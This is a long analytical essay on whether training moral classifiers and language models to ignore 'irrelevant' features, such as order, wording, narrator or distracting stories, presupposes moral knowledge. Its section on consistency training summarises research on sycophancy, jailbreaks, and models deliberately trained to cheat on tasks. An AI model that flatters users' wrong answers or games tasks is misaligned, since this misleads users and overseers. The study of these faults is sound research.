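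A later meta-analysis, *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023), examined disgust as a lasting trait rather than a mood and found a clearer link. Across 72,443 people, those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly (r = 0.23). Landy and Goodwin warn that the causation in such a link could run the other way, since strict people may pay more attention to other people's mess. Either way, a group of annotators with many easily disgusted members would probably give consistently harsher labels.

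### The case and the occasion

Order and mood are the easiest influences to justify treating as irrelevant, because doing so requires only the premise that the correct verdict depends on the case and not on the occasion of judging it. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of hearing a scenario in a Scottish accent. A person can tell that the accent can't make diverting a boxcar wrong without knowing whether diverting it is wrong. Treating the length of an answer as irrelevant, by contrast, requires some view of what makes answers good.

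Some people would reject even this premise. If a moral judgment only reports the speaker's feelings at the time, someone who condemns an act on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday can be right both times. Landy and Goodwin also mention the view that moral disapproval partly consists of disgust. That view challenges the premise less, because its supporters can still distinguish disgust at an act from disgust at a smell in the room.

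A more practical objection is that reading one case can help people understand the next. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless suggests that reading Switch first may draw attention to the fact that the person in Switch diverts an existing threat, while reading Push first may draw attention to the fact that this person also acts. Either feature could be morally relevant. The correct verdict would still be the same in either order, but people might be more likely to reach it in one order than in the other.

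### When different words describe the same act

Wording is harder to dismiss as irrelevant because it is part of the item being judged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study also asked participants to choose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same programs described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32 percent when they described people saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

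These wordings seem equivalent, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in that version. They doubt this explanation because participants' choices in a second scenario moved toward the pattern for the wording they had seen first. Demaree-Cotton excludes studies of this type from her average because, she argues, choosing a program differs from judging whether an act is wrong. A gap of 47 points would mean that at most 53 percent of choices were unaffected.

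It is even less clear that a verdict should stay the same when the person acting changes. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19 percent said yes when the text addressed the reader as "you", and 53 percent when the person was "Jim". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 percent saying yes for "you" and 9 percent for "Jim". Tobia and colleagues regarded the change as almost always irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

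"Killed" and "let die" are the hardest wordings to handle. Suppose a doctor switches off a ventilator at the patient's request. One annotator reads that the doctor killed the patient, and another reads that the doctor let the patient die. If both know all the facts, the phrases describe the same act, and any difference between the annotators' labels comes from the wording. But if they have only the sentence, "killed" may suggest a lethal injection, so they may be judging different acts.

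Many people think the difference between killing and letting die matters morally. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, participants considered whether saving people by actively killing one person is worse than saving them by allowing one to die. Between 44 and 59 percent said it is, depending on the group and the order of the cases. A pair penalty that made a model treat "killed" and "let die" alike would therefore impose one side of a moral dispute. People on the other side would consider many of these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that the two versions should get different labels.

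### Randomizing and averaging

Researchers can correct for order without a pair penalty or special training by randomly assigning the order for each annotator and averaging the labels. *The Survey questions*, from PhilPapers, describes a survey of philosophical views that shuffled both its questions and the answer options each time they appeared.

Suppose 1,000 annotators read about two nurses. One tells a dying man a comforting lie, and the other lies to a patient to hide her own mistake. The comforting lie is approved by 70 percent of those who read about it first and 50 percent of those who read about it second. If the researchers assign 500 people to each order, 60 percent approve overall. Another team using the same method would get about the same figure, so the result no longer depends on which case a researcher chose to put first.

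But nothing shows that 60 percent is correct. Reading about the cover-up may help annotators see that lying takes away the dying man's chance to decide how to spend his remaining time. In that case, the 50 percent figure comes from people who understood the case better, and averaging moves the label away from their judgment. Or the cover-up may simply make people suspicious of nurses, so that 70 percent is the better figure. Averaging removes the dependence on order without showing which explanation is right, just as Garg and colleagues' methods could make two toxicity scores equal at either 0.61 or 0.14.

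Researchers could instead use only each person's first verdict. This also removes the order effect, but it discards anything people learn by comparing cases. Michael Otsuka, in another comment on Schwitzgebel's post, notes that Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test used this method, which excluded the influence of other cases. For Switch in the 2015 study, first verdicts alone would average 3.2, compared with 3.7 for both orders together.

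Researchers can't assign moods as easily as they can vary order and wording, but they can spread each item's labels over different people and times of day. Doing this at random balances many influences that nobody has identified, whereas a penalty targets only the variable it specifies. Random assignment can't remove influences that all the annotators share.

Averaging over wordings works only if the wordings describe the same act. If "killed" and "let die" describe different acts, the average doesn't measure people's judgment of either one. Researchers should record the order and wording each annotator saw. They can then report the 70 and 50 percent along with the 60 percent average, and look for reasons behind the gap before using the average as a label.

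## Irrelevant details and narration in language models' moral verdicts

Language models also change their moral verdicts when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Two studies from 2026 measured this, one by putting unrelated stories before moral questions and the other by editing people's accounts of their own conflicts. Both tested models without retraining them. Consistency training could make such verdicts steadier, but it trains the model to repeat its verdict on the unaltered question, even when that verdict is wrong.

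### Unrelated stories before a moral question

For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors": 30 short texts and 30 images, each set with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. They took the texts from a psychological database of first-person stories and rewrote them to address the reader as "you". In a pleasant story, you eat breakfast with the newspaper on a Saturday. In a neutral one, you brush out a stiff hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a station. After the story, the word "Later" introduced the moral question.

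The main test used MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In the other 680, both actions break some moral rule. For each rule, such as "do not deceive", the researchers took the scenarios in which one action follows the rule and the other violates it. They then calculated

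M = p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(violate)),

where p is the probability that the model chooses that action. If a model gives the honest action 0.72 and the dishonest one 0.08, with the rest going to invalid answers, M is 0.9. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so option order could not affect the score.

The table gives the average of M, in percent, for the clear cases with text distractors.

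| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues report that the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, fell by over 30 percent. The table shows a drop of 29.7 points, or 31 percent of the starting score. But neutral stories alone lowered the score by 20.5 points, so about two thirds of the drop came from putting any story before the question. The results for Qwen3-4B are better evidence that emotional tone matters, because neutral stories slightly raised its score and unpleasant ones lowered it by 12 points.

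The effects on GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, were small. Across MoralChoice and two other datasets, adding a story made no statistically significant difference in 24 of 30 comparisons. One of the six exceptions is the fall of about one point shown in the table. The other five come from Norm Bank, a collection of moral judgments compiled by Jiang and colleagues. On that dataset, GPT-4.1's average probability of calling an act wrong rose from 29.0 percent without a story to 32.2 percent after pleasant stories, 32.8 percent after unpleasant ones and 35.5 percent after neutral ones. Emotion can't be the main cause, since the neutral stories had the largest effect.

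Unpleasant stories didn't always make models harsher. On 250 posts from a Reddit forum about everyday conflicts, Qwen3-4B's average probability of blaming only the writer fell from 48.5 percent to 22.1 percent after neutral stories and 12.4 percent after unpleasant ones. Shaw and colleagues say their results mostly mirror human psychology, but Landy and Goodwin found little reliable evidence that incidental disgust changes people's verdicts, so the smaller models may be more easily swayed than people.

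Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it.

### Deciding which stories are irrelevant

Shaw and colleagues manually removed emotionally extreme stories, such as those about a death in the family, because these events could excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson. The first rule is sensible, since a man whose father died this morning may break a promise to help a friend move house. But applying it requires deciding which misfortunes excuse people from which duties. A sleepless night, for example, is a good reason to refuse to drive someone home, but not to ignore an injured stranger.

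Whether a story is irrelevant therefore depends on the scenario it is paired with. The researchers paired every story with every scenario, which gives about 41,000 combinations for MoralChoice alone, but they describe reviewing the stories rather than the combinations. They acknowledge that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and don't guarantee it for all purposes.

Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the question. MoralChoice asks "Which of the following would you do?", and the stories happen to "you", so a model may take this as a request to predict behavior. In one chain of reasoning, Qwen3-4B considered that a story about a dirty roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. A bad mood doesn't justify leaving a hit-and-run victim in the road, but it is relevant to predicting whether someone will stop. The Norm Bank questions avoid this problem by asking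 whether somebody else's act is wrong. Unpleasant stories still raised Qwen3-4B's average probability of answering "wrong" from 11.9 to 33.1 percent, while neutral stories raised it to 16.9 percent. At least for that model, predicting behavior doesn't fully explain the effect.

### Edited accounts of everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post:

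- three with surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one;
- two with changes to the narration;
- six with a sentence meant to sway the reader for or against the narrator.

Four other models made 129,156 judgments of the edited posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or answer that they needed more information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post. The table gives flip rates in percent. The last column shows how often the three runs on the original post did not all give the same verdict.

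| Model | Surface edits | Narration | Persuasion | Disagreement without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface edits are largely within the models' ordinary variation. They measure that variation by how often three runs on the original disagree, which overstates it, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from their majority. If only two verdicts are plausible, a fourth run on the original would differ from the majority between one third and two thirds as often as the three runs disagree. That is about 3 to 6 percent of the time for the four models together, so surface edits probably have a small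 real effect. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3 percent is higher than even the 3.9 percent rate at which its three runs disagree.

Changes to the narration had a much larger effect, but not all of it comes from point of view. One of the two edits keeps the original posts' first-person narration but removes references to Reddit and replaces the forum's usual closing question with one such as "Am I at fault?" Verdicts flipped in 21.3 percent of these cases, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. The researchers also gave the models different instructions for each format, which slightly changed the question. For example, a man who forgets his sister's birthday is at fault, but few people would use the forum's word for him.

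A change from "I" to "she" may itself also be relevant to the verdict. Narrators have an interest in looking good, so a reader may reasonably trust an account more if it seems to come from a neutral observer. Rewriting can alter the facts of the story too. In one published example about a gaming chair, "my ex" becomes "their partner", and whether the couple have separated may affect who should keep the chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewrites can subtly change how much agency or intention the text conveys.

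They also varied how they asked for a verdict. The model gave its verdict before its explanation, gave its explanation first, or received the instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the verdicts from these three formats agreed in 67.6 percent of cases. Like the screen layouts that Kern and colleagues tested, these changes don't alter the case itself, so they are easier to call irrelevant than a change of narrator.

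The researchers conclude that how the question is asked matters more than any edit to the post. However, their sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The 67.6 percent figure therefore probably understates agreement on typical posts, and it isn't directly comparable with the flip rates in the table. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

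### Edits that may add evidence

One of the persuasion edits adds a claim that the other party has "done this kind of thing before". In an example about a mother-in-law's car expenses, the narrator now complains that she always expects others to pay for her luxuries. This type of edit flipped 10.6 percent of verdicts. Gemini was instructed not to change any events, but a claim about past behavior adds events. If true, the claim is relevant, because refusing a tenth request is easier to justify than refusing a first. If the narrator may be exaggerating, a careful reader will give the claim less weight but won't ignore it. Training a model to ignore such sentences would make its verdicts more consistent but worse.

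Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expect verdicts to stay the same after surface and narration edits, but say that changes after persuasion edits could reflect either reasonable responses to new evidence or susceptibility to rhetoric. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A narrator's claim of innocence is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His later opinion can't change what he did, but the edit also removed his doubt. In another post, the same type of edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse doesn't affect whether shouting was wrong, but many people think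 it affects how much blame someone deserves. So the two versions should get the same label if the label is about whether the act was wrong, but perhaps not if it is about how much blame the person deserves.

Even a surface edit can remove relevant information. In a post about body image, Gemini deleted the sentence that gave the narrator's age, sex, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

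Two raters checked 100 of the edited posts. Both found that every edit preserved the core conflict, and both passed 94 edits overall. One rater found unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8. They gave the same answer for 75 edits, so at least one rater saw an unintended change in 26 edits, but both saw one in only a single edit. Their agreement on unintended changes is no better than chance. Preserving the core conflict is also a weak standard, because the dispute with the mother-in-law is the same even with the sentence about her habits.

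*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by testing models with negated questions. A model gives contradictory answers if it answers yes both when asked whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth and when asked whether the doctor should not. Researchers can identify the contradiction by logic alone, without taking a view about lying.

### Training a model to ignore alterations

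The pairs in these studies could also be used for training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of a method for training a model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the clean one.

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which comes from earlier work, the model first answers the clean prompt. Call this answer y and the altered prompt p′. Training then minimizes

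−log P(y | p′),

which makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. It minimizes the average squared difference between the activations for the two prompts, using only the final stretch of text that they share.

Consistency training needs no human labels, unlike Garg and colleagues' training with a pair penalty. It uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as a fixed target and moves the answer to the altered prompt toward it.

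To study sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues added a statement to multiple-choice questions saying that the user preferred a wrong answer. BCT and ACT both made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt that answer, and worked about equally well. BCT did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered questions. It also worked better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction.

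*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other problems, including prompts that lead a model to adopt the persona of a historical villain. BCT reduced each of the new problems, but training on internal activations worsened the frustration a model displayed when a user repeatedly rejected its answers.

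Gautam and colleagues describe consistency training in terms of three choices: the alteration, the output or internal state that should stay the same, and the measure of difference. A developer who chooses an alteration is treating whatever it changes as a nuisance variable. Using the sentence about the mother-in-law's habits as the alteration would teach the model that repeated behavior doesn't matter.

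### When the clean verdict is wrong

Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training makes existing good behavior more robust but doesn't teach new good behavior. It also copies errors. Suppose a model is asked whether a landlord may read a tenant's letters, and it wrongly answers "acceptable" 90 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of the time after an unpleasant story. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) will usually train the model to answer "acceptable" after the story too. If the training succeeds, the model will be wrong 90 percent of the time with or without the story.

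Consistency training can still raise accuracy overall. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 clean cases correctly. Adding an irrelevant story makes it wrong on 15 of those 80 and, by luck, right on 5 of the other 20, so it gets 70 right. Perfect consistency training would correct the 15 new errors and undo the 5 lucky successes, restoring the score to 80. The model would still make its 20 original errors with or without the story, so a test that only counts flips, or changes in verdict, would not detect them. Flips can be a useful warning, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found them more often in cases where a model's verdict already varied between runs.

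Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to have a particular fault and then applied consistency training. In models that confirmed users' wrong arithmetic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and BCT by 10.0. The result for BCT is uncertain, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. According to Africa and Mani, consistency training had worked for Irpan and colleagues because their models usually gave non-sycophantic answers to clean prompts, while Africa and Mani's models often did not.

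However, ACT and BCT don't always make bad starting behavior worse. In models trained to cheat on tasks, ACT reduced cheating by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a coherent habit that persists when the prompt changes, whereas cheating takes many fragile forms. They didn't test a moral prejudice that a model expresses in every context, but it would presumably behave more like sycophancy.

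Consistency training would probably help with MoralChoice's clear cases, because all four models scored above 96 percent on them without a story. But developers need it least there, since the right answers are known and could be used as labels. In the disputed cases, GPT-4.1 scored 70.9 percent without a story, and there is no agreed answer to check it against, so training would only make its first choice harder to change. For the Reddit posts, it isn't obvious which version is free of irrelevant influences. The original gives only the narrator's side, and the third-person rewrite may lose details. Where the two versions lead to different verdicts, the developer's choice between them would determine the verdict.

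### Training on moral arguments

Few studies seem to have trained models specifically to keep their moral verdicts constant. The closest example, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, but rewarded good arguments rather than constant verdicts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged every pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. Training favored the arguments that won these comparisons.

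The table shows the results on other datasets, in percent.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The trained model was less affected by the order of the options, but its judgment did not improve on the other measures. The evidence is limited to one small model, with one training run per variant. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. This reduced order flips to 2.1 percent and siding with both narrators to 26.8 percent, but the model accepted the user's framing more often, in 29.0 percent of posts.

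Averaging a model's verdicts over both orders of the options removes the effect of order without any training, as it does with human annotators. Averaging works less well for removing the effect of who tells the story. If a model always sides with the narrator, averaging its verdicts on both parties' accounts gives each party half the blame, whatever they did.

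## Whether choosing the nuisance presupposes the moral knowledge to be learned

A developer who trains a model to ignore which party tells the story has already decided that the narrator's identity has no bearing on who is to blame. That decision did not come from the labels. It suggests that these methods may be circular:

1. To enforce invariance, someone has to say which influences should not change the prediction.
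2. To say that something should not change a moral verdict is to make a moral claim.
3. The model was supposed to learn what matters morally from the labels.
4. Therefore, whoever enforces invariance supplies part of the moral knowledge that the labels were supposed to provide.

This conclusion is modest, because someone can supply part of the moral knowledge and still learn the rest from the labels. A more damaging objection would be that anyone able to choose the right nuisance variables already knows the right verdicts and so doesn't need the labels. Legal scholars and philosophers have had much the same dispute about equality and discrimination.

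### Treating like cases alike

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like cases alike is superfluous. Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) sets out Westen's reasoning. No two people are alike in every respect, so a principle that required complete likeness would apply to nobody. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if any likeness were enough, everyone would have to receive the same treatment. The principle must therefore concern people who are alike in the respects that matter morally. Identifying those respects requires a rule for how to treat people with certain characteristics. But anyone who has that rule can apply it to each person, and like cases will then automatically receive like treatment.

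Similarly, an invariance requirement has no content until somebody chooses the nuisance variable. It could range from ignoring no features, which allows any predictions, to ignoring every feature, which forces the model to give every item the same prediction.

However, Westen's charge that the principle is superfluous doesn't apply to invariance. His rules specify how to treat people, whereas a claim that some feature is irrelevant is much weaker. Someone can know that a tenant's hair colour has no bearing on whether her landlord may read her letters without knowing whether he may read them. No list of irrelevant features implies any verdict. If a set of yes-or-no verdicts satisfies an invariance requirement, so does the same set with every verdict reversed, because any two cases that had equal verdicts still do. A model that approves of cruelty and condemns kindness can therefore be as invariant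 as one that gets both right, and we can distinguish them only by using the labels.

Burton objects that rules also depend on judgments of likeness. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech. To decide whether it protects someone who hangs the state governor in effigy, a court must compare the act with others, such as giving a speech against the governor or killing someone. The rule doesn't determine which resemblance matters. Burton concludes that Westen's reasoning proves too much, because it would make rules as empty as equality. If he is right, verdicts and judgments about relevance depend on each other throughout the law, and the same dependence in machine learning does not discredit invariance.

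A developer can also ignore a feature without believing it is irrelevant. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* makes a similar point about precedent, which leads courts to treat different cases alike in order to serve other goals. A platform might ignore identity words that occasionally matter because it thinks deleting harmless comments does more damage than missing some abuse. This is still a value judgment, but it concerns how harmful each kind of error is, not whether a particular comment is abusive.

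### What changes when only race changes

Counterfactual invariance also requires deciding what stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, rejects the common view that racial discrimination is the difference that race alone makes to otherwise identical people. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) attributes the rejected view to Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal inference. In the sketch that Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to, Eddie Murphy wears make-up to pass as white, and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. Similarly, researchers conducting audit studies present employers with applicants who have the same qualifications but seem to belong to different races.

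Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social position created by a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity. Skin color and names signal this position, which can change the meaning of everything else on an application. For example, average school quality differs between black and white neighborhoods in most major US cities, so an employer may interpret the same high school diploma differently for a black and a white applicant. Researchers could put a mostly white school on both applications, or an integrated one. Either way, they have to decide which qualifications should count as equal, and she argues that this requires a view of what is fair.

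Kohler-Hausmann still accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination. She thinks they are convincing because most people agree that applicants with the qualifications shown deserve the same treatment. Where people disagree about that, a counterfactual can't settle whether the treatment was discriminatory. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that certain Asian American applicants with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 95 percent if Harvard had treated them as African American. Kohler-Hausmann points out that people can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether the policy was discriminatory.

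Garg and colleagues' word swaps are in effect an audit study of a toxicity classifier. Replacing "gay" with "straight" doesn't require imagining the same person with a different identity. But the swap can change what the rest of the sentence means, as in asymmetric counterfactuals, where the two versions deserve different labels. A developer who requires equal scores for a pair has therefore judged that the identity word makes no moral difference in that sentence. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is weaker for features such as typing errors, which are not social categories.

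Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply similar objections to algorithms. In one of their examples, a university rejects Nora, who is Latina, and someone asks whether it would have admitted her if she had not been. The answer may be no if her exam score stays fixed, but yes if she would have attended a better school and scored higher. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that no neutral standard determines which of these two versions of Nora is more similar to the real one.

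Some methods let developers remove only certain effects of race and keep those that pass through causal paths "deemed 'fair'" (Phenomenal World, 2019). Developers might keep an effect that passes through exam scores and remove one that passes through names. They have to make a separate moral decision for each path. Researchers can instead study only how people react to perceived race, an approach that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant view in causal research. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they perceive as race either.

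Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject every use of counterfactuals. They list ten kinds of choices that developers should explain openly, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and why they held other facts fixed. Explaining these choices makes them easier to challenge, but the choices still come from the developers.

### Features that matter only in some cases

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing a counterfactual pair, two cases that differ only in that feature. In an example by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

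Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticizes what he calls contrast arguments, which draw general conclusions from such pairs. They assume that if a feature makes a difference in one case, it makes a difference in every case. This would be true if the badness of an act were a sum of separate contributions. Let k be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let m be 1 if the person acts from malice and 0 otherwise. An additive formula is

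badness = a·k + b·m.

Changing k from 0 to 1 always adds a. If it adds nothing for Smith and Jones, then a is zero, and killing is no worse than letting die anywhere. But suppose the two features interact:

badness = a·k + b·m + c·k·m.

Changing k now adds a + c·m. If c equals −a, killing is no worse than letting die when both people are malicious, but it is worse when neither is. Smith and Jones could then be equally bad even though it matters whether a well-meaning doctor kills a patient or lets the patient die. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of values that aren't additive, such as tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish.

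A developer who finds that changing a feature makes no difference in a few carefully judged pairs can't conclude that the feature is irrelevant throughout the dataset. To justify requiring invariance throughout, the developer has to know how the feature interacts with the rest of each case.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy argues that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, illegality usually counts against an act, but can count in its favor when someone is protesting against an unjust law. The color of a coat rarely matters morally, but it may matter at a funeral if the dead man's family asked everyone to wear black. If Dancy is right, a rule that a feature never matters is as doubtful as a rule that it always counts against an act.

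Dancy allows that some reasons may work the same way everywhere. Garrett Cullity, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, defends a weaker version of particularism on which some considerations vary from case to case and others don't. These views therefore allow some features to be declared irrelevant, but they require a justification for each one. They also suggest that labels for a wide range of cases contain information about when a feature matters, which requiring invariance across all cases would remove.

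### How much one declaration assumes

A hypothetical calculation shows how much moral information we supply by declaring a feature irrelevant. Suppose broken promises differ only in whether the promise was public, whether somebody relied on it, whether breaking it prevented an injury, and whether it was made under threat. Each feature is either present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of case. In each kind, breaking the promise is either wrong or not wrong, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of verdicts.

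If a developer declares that it never matters whether a promise was public, the 16 cases form eight pairs, and both members of each pair must get the same verdict. This leaves 2⁸ = 256 of the original 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of verdicts, so the declaration excludes 99.6 percent of them. But the labels still have to determine eight verdicts, instead of 16.

A more cautious developer might say that publicity is irrelevant only when nobody relied on the promise. The eight cases without reliance then form four pairs, each with a shared verdict, while the eight cases with reliance remain separate. That leaves 12 verdicts to determine from the labels, so 2¹² = 4,096 sets of verdicts remain possible.

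These figures treat every set of verdicts as equally plausible at the start. Under that assumption, the chance that publicity never affects the verdict is only 1 in 256, which is far too low for many features. Most people expect only a few features of a case to affect the verdict. The table shows how many sets of verdicts remain if the developer already accepts a limit on how many features matter.

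| How many of the four features can matter | Sets possible at the start | Publicity never matters | Publicity doesn't matter without reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 65,536 | 256 | 4,096 |
| At most two | 70 | 38 | 42 |
| At most one | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The 70 sets in the second row consist of two that ignore every feature, two for each single feature, and ten for each of the six pairs of features. Declaring publicity irrelevant rules out fewer than half of these sets, so it assumes far less than the first row suggests.

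The amount of moral knowledge assumed also depends on how doubtful the declaration was. In information theory, a statement adds log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability people gave it beforehand. With p at 1/256, the declaration adds eight bits, one for each of the eight verdicts that no longer have to be learned from the labels. It adds one bit if people thought it 50 percent likely, and about 0.01 bits if they were already 99 percent sure. Declaring hair colour irrelevant to a broken promise therefore assumes almost nothing, while declaring age irrelevant to who should receive a kidney assumes an answer to an open question.

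A mistake in the declaration can be serious even when it adds little information. If publicity matters in one of the eight pairs, an invariant model must get at least one case in that pair wrong, however many labels it learns from.

### Cases that nobody has labeled

A developer's partial knowledge can also extend the labels to new cases. Suppose annotators have judged that a landlord may not read the letters of a tenant named Smith, but nobody has judged the same act when the tenant is named Nguyen. The developer knows that the surname is irrelevant and declares it a nuisance variable. Together, the label and the declaration imply that reading Nguyen's letters is also wrong, although neither implies it alone. A developer who can choose the nuisance variable can therefore still learn from the labels.

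The same process spreads mistakes if the feature does matter in some of the new cases. A developer can reduce this danger by treating irrelevance as a presumption that enough labels can outweigh. Suppose two versions of a case have n labels each, and annotators call the first version wrong 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Training adds a pair penalty of λ|g − g′| to the ordinary prediction error, where g and g′ are the model's logits for the two versions. If the model can set the two predictions freely, it gives the first version a 0.9 − λ/n probability of being called wrong and the second 0.1 + λ/n. Once λ/n reaches 0.4, both probabilities are 0.5.

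With λ at 2 and four labels for each version, the scores are therefore equal. With 20 labels for each, they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the labels mostly outweigh the presumption. This happens only if the penalty is applied once per pair. Garg and colleagues' penalty is applied once per training comment, so it grows with the number of labels, and collecting more labels for the same comments would not outweigh it.

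Letting the labels override the developer's declaration is useful only if the labels are right. If the gap between 90 and 10 percent comes from a prejudice the annotators share, collecting more labels will restore the prejudice that the penalty was meant to remove. However many labels there are, the developer still has to decide whether a persistent difference is evidence against the declaration or is the bias itself.

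### Describing good judges

Another reply is to specify who should judge and under what conditions, without naming any irrelevant features of the case. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, describes competent judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagination. He does not define these judges by their verdicts or principles, because he wants to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them. That argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

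Rawls then adds conditions for the judgments themselves. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict and must feel certain of it. The case must involve a real conflict, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. Competent judges must generally agree on similar cases, and they must not reach their verdicts by consciously applying a moral theory.

Few moral labels meet these conditions. Excluding hypothetical cases rules out trolley problems and the invented scenarios in the ETHICS dataset. Verdicts on Reddit posts fail because they rest on only one party's account.

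The conditions also contain some moral assumptions. Rawls defines similar cases as those in which "the relevant facts and the competing interests are similar". Suppose competent judges condemn people who break public promises but excuse people who break private ones. If publicity is irrelevant, the judges are treating similar cases differently, so their judgments don't count. If publicity is relevant, the cases aren't similar, and the judgments may be stable. Applying the test therefore requires knowing whether publicity is relevant, which a developer also has to know before declaring it a nuisance variable.

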